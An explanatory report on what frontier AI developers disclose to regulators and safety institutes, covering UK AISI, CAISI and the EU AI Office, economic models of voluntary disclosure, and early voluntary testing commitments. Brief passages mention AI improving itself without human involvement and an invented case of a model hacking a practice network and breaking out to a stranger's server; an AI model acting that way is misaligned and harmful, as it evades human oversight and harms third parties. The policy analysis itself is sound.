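# How frontier AI developers deal with regulators and safety institutes

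## Who the parties are and what passes between them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to find out what these companies' models can do, and a few legislatures have required the companies to report certain things. Dealings between the companies and governments range from signed testing agreements to a phone call between a prime minister and a chief executive.

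In all of these dealings, the developer knows relevant facts that the other party cannot observe, which economists call an information asymmetry. The developer trains the model, runs the first tests, sees how its own engineers use it and picks the launch date. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its testing body, attributed the "large insight gaps" between industry, government and the public to technical complexity, competition, legal issues and safety concerns. It said that most testing of the most advanced systems happened inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

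### The public bodies

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, set rules or impose penalties. A safety institute tests and studies advanced AI models but usually has no power to compel a company or block a release. The main testing bodies in London and Washington are safety institutes, so the officials who work most closely with the models tend to have no legal power over the companies that make them.

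Britain's institute is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Under its founding paper, it is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. It can test a model only if the developer agrees to provide access. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI had no legal power to require access. A House of Commons committee wants a separate regulator with the power to pause risky training and prohibit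 deployment. The committee's list of ten weaknesses in British safeguards, which appears in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, includes the lack of any statutory power to access a model.

The American counterpart was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits a late September order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change*. This report calls the body CAISI throughout.

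CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It can test models before and after release, and in classified settings. It works by agreement with developers and cannot fine them. Although CAISI is part of NIST, two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

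The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), led by Sean Cairncross, is a White House policy office that does not run a model-testing programme and cannot fine developers. Its role in AI review comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults the National Cyber Director and others, then uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

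In practice, a request from the White House carries more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. Politico reported in September 2026 that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The companies also know that the federal government has other tools. In June it had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called that episode chaotic and possibly a preview of how regulation would go. This is why the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. That may overstate the law, but it seems a fair description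 of what a company's lawyers have to think about.

The division between CAISI and ONCD is also changing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage CAISI, and three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. The news website The Information reported this, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

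The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* described it as still setting itself up, with a mandate to evaluate frontier models. Since August 2026 it has also had enforcement powers, so the Commission can demand documents, examine a model and fine its provider.

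In the United States, binding duties come mainly from the states. A 2025 California law requires frontier developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 places a comparable office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither office is responsible for testing models.

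| Body | Can it test a model? | Can it demand information? | Can it fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No |
| CAISI | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if the developer takes part | No | No |
| ONCD | No | No, it can only ask | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No | It receives the reports that state law requires | No, the attorney general sues |

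### What a developer can hand over

The most direct thing a company can share is the model itself. Testing by an outside body before a model's public release is usually called pre-deployment testing. A commercial model is trained to refuse dangerous requests and has filters that block them, so a tester who asks it to break into a server may learn only that it declines. A reduced-safeguard model has some or all of those protections removed so that testers can measure what it can do. CAISI's partners frequently supply such versions, according to NIST. An official who wants to know how much the safeguards prevent needs to test both versions.

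Companies can also share their own test results and describe their safeguards, including what the filters block, who watches for misuse, and what happens to an account that is flagged. They can describe their security practices, which cover how they stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) and how well they isolate the computers on which they run dangerous tests. They can also report incidents, meaning cases in which something has already gone wrong.

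The last kind of information concerns models that only the company's own staff use. A developer can run a model internally for months before launch, or never launch it at all, and a rule that applies at release does not cover this internal use. The Commons committee's list also includes insufficient control of internal deployment. The subject has become more pressing because companies now use AI to build their next models. UK AISI told the prime minister in November 2026 that this trend had brought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Testing the products a company sells cannot show how far it has moved towards such self-improvement.

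### One finding, four channels

All of this reaches officials through four channels: model access, written documents, private briefings and incident notices. Suppose a developer is six weeks from launching a new model. Its own staff test the model on a practice network that copies a mid-sized company's systems. With no human help, the model breaks in, steals passwords and takes over the main server. What an official can find out about this depends on the channel.

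**Model access.** If the company gives UK AISI or CAISI access to the model, officials can try the attack again on networks of their own design and see how often it works and what it costs to run. They still do not see how the company trained the model, whether a stronger version already exists on its servers, or what its engineers are doing with this one. They may not know whether customers will get the version they tested. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because a team with the model for a few weeks may not have found the right tools or instructions. The British founding paper raised the possibility that evaluators underestimate what a system can do.

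**Written documents.** The company will also write up the finding. Some of it goes into the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The company may also compare the result with its frontier safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An official can learn from these documents which test the company ran, what the model scored and which safeguards the company then added. Specialists can take their time studying a document and compare it with last year's. But the company chose the tests and the wording. An official cannot tell from the documents whether the company left out an unfavourable run, and the significance of a result "below our threshold" depends on where the company set that threshold. MPs on the Commons committee heard that companies apply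 different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

Companies also brief officials privately by phone. A company can call an official the day after a test, weeks before any document exists, and can share things nobody would put in writing, such as that its engineers disagree about the result or that the launch may slip. Such contact is ordinary in Britain. De Zoete described UK AISI as being "in daily conversation" with industry partners. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026 and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. The official on a call hears what the caller selects and may not know enough to ask the right follow-up questions. Calls also leave little record, and colleagues in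 another department may never learn that one took place.

On the facts so far, the developer probably has nothing to report in an incident notice, because a frightening result on a sealed practice network is still a test result. If the model got out of the practice network on a second run and broke into a stranger's server, that would be an incident. A notice would give officials a date, a victim and a first account of the damage. It would contain little about the cause, which the company may not yet understand, and nothing about near misses that didn't count as reportable. Because a notice arrives after the harm, it is the worst of the channels for warning officials and perhaps the hardest to dispute.

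The channels are more useful together. A briefing can alert an official to a model worth testing, and a test gives the official results to check the system card against. An official who gets only one of them has to take a lot on trust.

### In confidence and in public

A company can give officials any of this information without publishing it, so a company that tells the government a lot may still tell the public little.

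Legislatures do not automatically learn what their own officials know. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July for a meeting with UK AISI and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when members would be away. Private advice can also become public quickly. UK AISI wrote to Burnham, the prime minister, about the growing risks, and on 30 November he had the institute publish the letter. The US government has moved towards secrecy. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, as ABC News reported. The administration reportedly settled its framework for reviewing covered frontier models that same month, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unpublished.

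There are decent reasons for confidentiality, starting with trade secrets. A developer that lends out an unreleased model exposes its most valuable property, so the June order makes access subject to rules on intellectual property, insider risk and nondisclosure. Without such terms, a company would have good reason to share less. Confidentiality also helps prevent misuse. In the invented case, a full account of how the model got into the practice network would help attackers, and if hospitals run software with the same weakness, publishing the account before there is a patch puts them at risk. Some of the material is also classified from the start. The British founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

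The first argument for openness is that it helps expose mistakes. Under the June order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch an error. The people who bear the risk also have some claim to know about it. American road-safety officials, for example, publish crash-test data that car buyers can act on. And if elected politicians are to decide how much risk a country should accept, as the Commons committee thinks they must, someone has to explain the risk to them in a form they can debate.

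These positions are often about different pieces of information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the attack benchmarks classified and still publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they are under review. Governments could similarly protect the details of an attack while disclosing that a test took place and on which model, since those facts usually don't need protecting. Yet they are often reticent about these too. The Indian Express reported that when Britain's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that UK AISI was testing the latest models, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

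### Capacity and capture

Regulator capacity, an idea from the study of regulation, comes up constantly in this subject. It means the staff, money, technical skill, security clearance and legal power that a public body has for obtaining and using information. Having one of these does not make up very well for lacking another. In the invented case, a state office may have a right to the incident report but nobody who can read the attack log attached to it, while UK AISI has people who could read the log but no right to see it. An expert without clearance cannot look at the NSA's benchmark.

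Turnover at CAISI also matters. It hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the parent agency, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. A company that has dealt with three directors in half a year probably knows more about the history of the relationship than the government does.

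Regulatory capture happens when a public body's decisions are steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public interest. Critics of CAISI's new ties to the White House worry about something similar, that somebody might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology companies. Others told the Associated Press (AP) that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The AP's story contains no example of an altered finding. Political control also differs from capture by industry, since the same administration that might protect a company shut foreigners out of Anthropic's model in June.

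From outside, regulatory capture and lack of capacity can be very hard to tell apart. An office that publishes nothing may be protecting the industry, but it may equally have lost its staff or signed a nondisclosure agreement. The companies' behaviour is ambiguous too. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would be odd if it wanted weak oversight but is consistent with hoping for a friendly overseer. To show capture, an investigator needs a decision that favoured the industry and some reason to think it would otherwise have gone differently.

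### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about what companies tell officials is scattered and of very uneven quality. Economic theory helps predict when a company gains by disclosing information, but only for the incentives the theorist included. Agreements and statutes show what companies have promised or are required to do, but are poor evidence of what they do. Published government tests show only what officials could measure with the access they had, and don't cover models that officials weren't given access to.

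Researchers who compare and score companies work mostly from public documents, so a company that is frank with officials in private can score badly. Incident timelines show how many days passed before an official heard of an event, but only for incidents that came to light. Former employees and interviewees can describe the inside of a company, though the people who agree to talk are seldom typical of its staff. Meeting records, lobbying disclosures and leaked requests reveal some informal dealings, but the most informal ones leave no record. Comparing governments comes closest to an experiment on the effects of government capacity, because the same developer deals with different offices in the same month. However, those offices also differ in many other ways, including whether the developer is based in their country.

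## When a company gains by telling a regulator what it knows

Economists have analyzed the incentives for voluntary disclosure mainly in cases where sellers face buyers or managers face investors. A developer dealing with an official is in much the same position, because it also knows more than the other side and chooses what to disclose. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) called such encounters persuasion games and gave a regulated firm and its regulator as an example.

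### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the central result, which economists call unravelling, with a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes about the contents, but he can't get away with a lie because the buyer can count the apples later. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

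Suppose five developers have tested their safeguards and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Each wants the official to think well of it, perhaps because that brings lighter supervision. Disclosing a score is free, and nobody can fake one. If all five keep quiet, the official's best guess about each is the average, 50, so the two companies that scored higher gain by disclosing their scores. That lowers the average of the remaining three to 30, which gives the company that scored 50 a reason to disclose too.

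| Scores of the silent developers | Official's guess about each | Who gains by coming forward |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer is left, and the regulator can infer from its silence that it is the worst. The companies don't have to go through these rounds, because each can work out in advance how they end.

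Grossman found that this holds even for a monopolist selling to first-time buyers. That matters for frontier AI because officials often face a new product from one of very few companies. Grossman also distinguished laws against lying from laws that require disclosure, and found that a law against lying is enough where his assumptions hold.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The buyer must be able to check the claim for free. A count of apples can be checked this way, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. The claim must also be easy to explain. Grossman remarks that explaining a doctor's research on ulcers to a patient might take four years of medical training, and a regulator without technical staff is in the patient's position.

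Silence must also have consequences for the company. Grossman's buyer pays less for an unlabelled box, but a safety institute has no comparable penalty. If UK AISI suspects the worst of a silent developer, it can do little beyond warning ministers. An official must also know that a model exists to draw any conclusion from a company's silence about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which models a company runs only for its own staff. Regulators need facts about a model's training and use to establish that it falls under their authority, but they often lack the power to demand those facts until they have established it.

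A seller that cannot prove the quality of its product can sometimes offer a warranty instead. A carmaker may be unable to describe how well it builds its cars, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down. According to Grossman's analysis, buyers will be suspicious of a carmaker that offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms, but this would give little assurance if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or if nobody could trace it to a particular model.

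### When disclosure has a price

Companies in real markets don't disclose everything, so economists looked for what stops the unravelling. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 stopped it by adding a cost of disclosure, according to Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Let q stand for a developer's safety, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let c be the cost of showing the evidence, in the same units as the official's opinion. Somewhere there is a developer, with safety t, that is indifferent between speaking and silence. If it speaks, it gets t − c. If it keeps quiet, the official lumps it in with all the developers below t, whose average safety is t/2. Setting these equal gives:

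t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

At a cost of 0.2, every developer with a safety level below 0.4 stays silent. At 0.5, no developer discloses, not even the safest. A moderate cost can therefore silence a large part of an industry, including some companies that aren't dangerous, and an official who assumes the worst about every silent company will be wrong about most of them.

A frontier developer needs staff time and legal advice to disclose information, and it risks leaking a trade secret or prompting others to act against it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to act against it, for instance by entering its market. In some equilibria the firm then discloses only middling results. Similarly, an AI company might like investors to hear that its model can do a skilled engineer's work, but the same news could lead a rival to imitate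 the model or a government to restrict it. Companies could therefore tell officials least about their weakest safeguards and strongest capabilities.

Confidentiality is one way to reduce the downside of disclosure for a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company if less becomes public. It sets out a range of terms, from publishing nothing to continuous public reporting. Under one intermediate option, the developer can block publication of the findings but must disclose the review's purpose and dates. If everything stays secret, outsiders cannot judge the quality of the review, and the company faces no public pressure to fix what the reviewers found.

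Companies as a group may want less disclosure than any one of them would choose alone. In these models, the official's opinion is right on average whatever the companies do. Disclosure therefore raises the official's opinion of some companies and lowers it of others without changing the average, while every company that discloses pays c. Smith notes that the firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. Such a commitment might hurt the public, since rivals and others can learn from what a company reveals. An industry could have an honest shared interest in reporting standards that require very little disclosure.

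### When nobody knows whether there is evidence

Cost is a good explanation for a company's silence when everyone knows that the company has the information, but officials often don't know that. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One answer economists took from his paper is that investors cannot tell whether a quiet manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea and found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

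Let p be the chance that a developer has evidence to show, and suppose that showing it is free. When an official meets silence, two groups could be behind it. A fraction 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their safety averages 1/2. A fraction p × t have a result below the threshold t and are hiding it, and their safety averages t/2. The indifferent developer is the one whose true safety equals the official's estimate of the silent:

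t = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

Its positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The table gives the threshold and the amount of hiding for several values of p.

| Chance that a developer has evidence (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
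|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Required testing raises p, provided the official knows that the tests took place. As p rises, the threshold falls, so companies can hide only worse results. But the share of developers that conceal something barely changes, going from 21% to 22% as the share with evidence goes from half to nine tenths. The official does get better at interpreting silence, which usually means that the company has no evidence when p is low and that it has a bad result when p is high. A testing rule has to reach nearly every developer to reduce concealment much.

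A test can also be inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose investigation sometimes fails to show whether his product is good. He speaks up when he knows it is good, but if he knows it is bad, he keeps quiet and lets buyers suppose that he couldn't find out. AI evaluations are often inconclusive, so this excuse will remain plausible even after testing becomes universal. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models these tests as giving only a lower bound on what a system can do, and warns that racing between companies can leave testing underdeveloped.

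With p at 0.5, a developer whose true safety is 0.1 gains from looking ignorant, because the official then estimates its safety at 0.41. This doesn't mean a company should avoid testing. If it can test in secret and hide a poor result, it should run the test, which can't hurt and might produce a result worth showing. A company can gain by not testing when results are hard to hide, because a court could demand them, a statute requires the company to report them or an employee might leak them. A company that privately expects to score 0.2 would then rather skip the test and keep the official's estimate of 0.41.

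Insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and there is evidence of this in cyber insurance.

One remedy is to penalise companies for failing to gather evidence. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from bank regulation, which makes banks hold a buffer of capital against losses. Banks learned to shrink the buffer by choosing favourable assumptions in their internal risk models, so regulators ruled that a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard figure. In the proposed scheme for AI, a company that tests too little has to hold a larger safety buffer. A penalty for missing evidence is probably easier to enforce than a penalty for hiding evidence, since an official can see that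 a report is absent without knowing what it would have contained.

### Choosing which evidence to show

So far we have assumed that each developer has one result. A real company has hundreds, so the regulator's capacity matters most directly here. Milgrom considered a salesman with N pieces of information and a buyer who can take in only k of them. He proved that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item he saw, but he still learns much less than he would from the full set. Twenty scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 average about 0.5, while the best three of them average about 0.9. An office with time to read only three of twenty test reports will tend to receive three good ones, so it would do better to pick the three itself.

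A company can also choose the test. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender designs an experiment and commits to revealing the outcome, whatever it is. Suppose 40% of models are safe, and an official will accept a release if the model is at least 50% likely to be safe. The company picks a test that passes every safe model and two thirds of the unsafe ones. Of 100 models, 40 safe and 40 unsafe pass, so a model that passes is 50% likely to be safe and the official accepts it. The official therefore accepts 80 models, half of them unsafe, even though the company hid nothing and the official reasoned correctly.

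The original solution assumes that a company commits to publishing its test results, though it could keep failed tests to itself. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a firm privately runs a number of studies that the regulator cannot observe and discloses whichever findings it likes, and the regulator takes this into account. The paper gives conditions under which the original solution is still an equilibrium. Under those conditions, making a company promise to publish every result would not by itself improve matters, because the company's advantage comes from designing the test. An official who wants to remove that advantage needs people who can design a harder test.

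### Dealing with the same official again

The models above describe a single encounter, and they seem to underestimate how often companies are candid. Managers of listed companies disclose bad news quite often, and Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often they do it. Fear of lawsuits may partly explain it. Managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, which is valuable only if they will need people to believe them later.

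An institute that rarely notices omissions cannot expect much candour from goodwill alone. Suppose that good relations with an institute are worth 1 a year to a developer, through expert testing and early news of policy, and that the developer values next year at 90% of this year. Suppose also that the institute ends the relationship if it catches the developer withholding something. If it always catches withholding, the developer will stay candid as long as it loses no more than 0.9 a year by doing so. If the institute catches one case in ten, that limit falls to about 0.47, and if it catches one in a hundred, the limit is 0.08.

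The institute's threat to break off relations may not be believable anyway, because UK AISI would lose its access to the models, which would hurt it at least as much as the company. This gives the institute a reason to be lenient, for example by softening a finding or not asking an awkward question. Companies don't have to request this, because officials can see that their future access depends on the tone they take now.

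Companies have the opposite worry, that an official will punish them for bad news they volunteer. The expected punishment is part of c, and by the earlier formula each 0.1 of it keeps another fifth of the industry silent. The standard answer is to punish concealment as well. If a silent developer expects a penalty of k, the threshold becomes t = 2(c − k), and full disclosure returns once k is as large as c. Because k is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery, a regulator that detects little needs very large fines. If c is 0.2 and one hidden result in ten comes to light, the penalty has to be 2, which is twice the difference between being thought perfectly safe and perfectly unsafe.

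The alternative is to make reporting less risky for the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems work better when those who report share an interest in disclosing a risk, or when the law gives them a safe harbour, which protects them from some of the legal consequences of what they report. It proposes combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends easy, anonymised reporting to a government database but warns against blanket immunity for any company that meets a standard. Such broad immunity would encourage companies to report harm, but it would also remove much of their reason to avoid it.

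A safe harbour only helps if companies trust the government to respect it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that proposals for AI regulation seldom consider the regulator as a threat. An agency with access to every frontier developer's secrets could use safety reports for surveillance, or retaliate against a company that had fallen out of political favour. Companies' lawyers have reason to take this risk seriously after the US government shut foreigners out of an Anthropic model in June 2026.

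### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered an answer to both worries in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin by trusting companies and persuading them, become tougher with a company that abuses the trust, and return to persuasion when the company reforms. They drew the regulator's measures as a pyramid. Conversation and advice form the wide base and should settle most cases. Warning letters come next, followed by civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. Persuasion works because a company knows that refusing to cooperate could lead to the more severe measures.

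On this account, a candid company has less to fear because the regulator discusses honest mistakes and penalizes cover-ups. The regulator can also be friendly without being weak. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that friendliness might lead to capture, so they proposed giving public interest groups the same information the regulator has and a seat at the negotiations.

Safety institutes have only the measures at the base of the enforcement pyramid, while the EU AI Office also has some from the upper levels. In Washington, uncertainty about which conduct triggers severe measures is a bigger problem than a shortage of them, and a company can't respond sensibly to an escalation it can't predict.

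In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected that companies also respond to competition, internal culture and money. These may matter more than the regulator, in which case a carefully judged warning letter changes nothing. Baldwin and Black added that climbing the pyramid step by step may be unsuitable where the risk is catastrophic, since the regulator may not get a second chance to act. In 2006, Christine Parker used evidence from Australian competition law to argue that a regulator that treats a breach as a serious wrong needs politicians to agree, and that business can lobby them not to.

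The catastrophe objection seems the most serious one for frontier AI. Under responsive regulation, a regulator learns about a company from its past behaviour, but new generations of models now arrive within months of each other. The approach suits routine matters such as late or incomplete reports better than the decision to release a dangerous model.

### Models written for AI and new technology

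Since 2024, theorists have begun to model AI developers and their regulators directly, though few of the models concern disclosure itself. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) comes closest to describing the developer's position. In its model, a developer privately learns about the harms and benefits of its technology and keeps deciding whether to continue. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, and wants a rule that performs well in the worst case. The best rule leaves research untaxed up to a fixed limit and stops it there, whatever the developer believes. Below the limit, the developer responds fully to what it learns. Under less robust rules, in the worst case a developer keeps going because it is weakly but increasingly optimistic, and the harm has no upper bound.

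This regulator never asks the developer anything. A hard limit is a crude substitute for information because it stops good projects along with bad ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that if the regulator can learn, it should adjust the limit as it learns, which is a formal argument for employing experts.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) takes the more traditional view of the regulator as a designer of rules for companies with private information. It relies on the revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s which states that if any scheme achieves a given outcome, so does one in which each company simply reports what it knows. The rules must still leave a company with bad news no worse off for reporting it than for lying, and that may mean tolerating some companies the regulator would prefer to stop.

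*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, with strict penalties for missing it. Weak rules that bind only the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no rules would. The penalties work only if the regulator can see how safe each product is, so the result is more useful for deciding whom to regulate than for working out how a regulator can learn the facts.

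In two other models, people need a reason to pay for monitoring, whereas the unravelling argument assumes that checking is free and somebody always does it. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users, developers and regulators gradually copy whatever behaviour has paid off for others, and a regulator may save money by monitoring less thoroughly. The outcome depends heavily on what regulators gain from monitoring properly. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, who must decide whether to pay for an accurate investigation of a developer's claims or risk giving bad advice.

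### Predictions about capacity and size

These theories make different predictions, some of which can be tested against the record of dealings since 2023. If the limit on what an office can absorb affects what companies disclose, a well-staffed office should receive a larger proportion of unfavourable results, not just more documents. The best test would compare what one developer sent about the same model to two offices with different staffing levels. If both received the same flattering selection, capacity matters less than Milgrom's result implies.

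Better official testing might, however, reduce what companies volunteer. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that the effect depends on whether the burden falls on hiding information or on disclosing it. When hiding is burdensome, one party's openness encourages openness in others. When disclosing is burdensome, openness by others can lead a party to say less, and the receiver may end up worse off even with better outside information. So companies could send fewer documents to a strong institute in a country with no penalty for concealment, but should send more to a strong regulator with real penalties.

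Jung and Kwon's model predicts that when outsiders discover something bad, a company that has withheld a poor but not terrible result gains a reason to publish it, to show that things are less bad than people fear. The test's date would show how long the company had withheld the result. A cluster of old results published just after an outside discovery would be good evidence of earlier withholding.

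Larger companies would be expected to disclose more, for two reasons. The first is that much of the cost of disclosure is fixed. If a proper submission costs $1 million, and an official's good opinion is worth $20 million to a large developer and $2.5 million to a small one, then c, the cost divided by that value, is 0.05 for the large company and 0.4 for the small one. Their thresholds are 0.1 and 0.8. The second is that large developers run more tests, and because officials know this, those developers cannot plausibly claim to have nothing to report. Either reason could explain why large companies disclose more, so that finding alone would not show which was responsible. A free testing service or a shorter form would mainly help small companies deterred by cost, while a testing requirement would mainly expose companies that stay silent because they can plausibly claim to have no results.

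Size also gives a developer bargaining power, which works against openness. An institute can do without a minor developer's cooperation, but it has little reason to exist without access to the leading models. If this leverage influences officials, they will probably tolerate late access, missing documents and narrow terms from the largest developers that they would not accept from small ones. The largest companies would then disclose the most but also get away with the most serious omissions, which a count of documents would miss.

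## The written terms of voluntary cooperation

If the largest developers can bargain for lenient terms, some of that leniency should appear in the documents they agreed to. Between July 2023 and September 2026, companies signed, accepted or announced eight sets of promises about testing and information. The scored comparisons of companies cover whether they kept those promises. The wording is good evidence of how much each side would commit to in writing, and most of it gives the company several ways to avoid doing what it promised.

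### Public pledges, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack new models before release to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model, and to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.

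A company that joins an industry forum has arguably kept its promise to work towards sharing information, even if it tells officials nothing. Companies could also choose and hire their own outside testers. The promises about particular models applied only to systems more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended all the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

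According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the companies agreed under Biden to share details with the Commerce Department's new testing division. That division did not exist when the companies made the July 2023 commitments, so the description better fits the 2024 agreements.

Britain sought a firmer commitment in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. After a group of governments met the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the British chair issued a statement on safety testing. It recorded a shared view that governments should have a part in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for national security and other serious harms. This came closer to promising officials access to the models themselves. But no company signed the statement, and it did not specify how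 long officials would have access to a model or which version they would get. UK AISI officials therefore had no clause to cite if they thought a company was stalling.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more detailed. The signatories included the large American developers, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, stating the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

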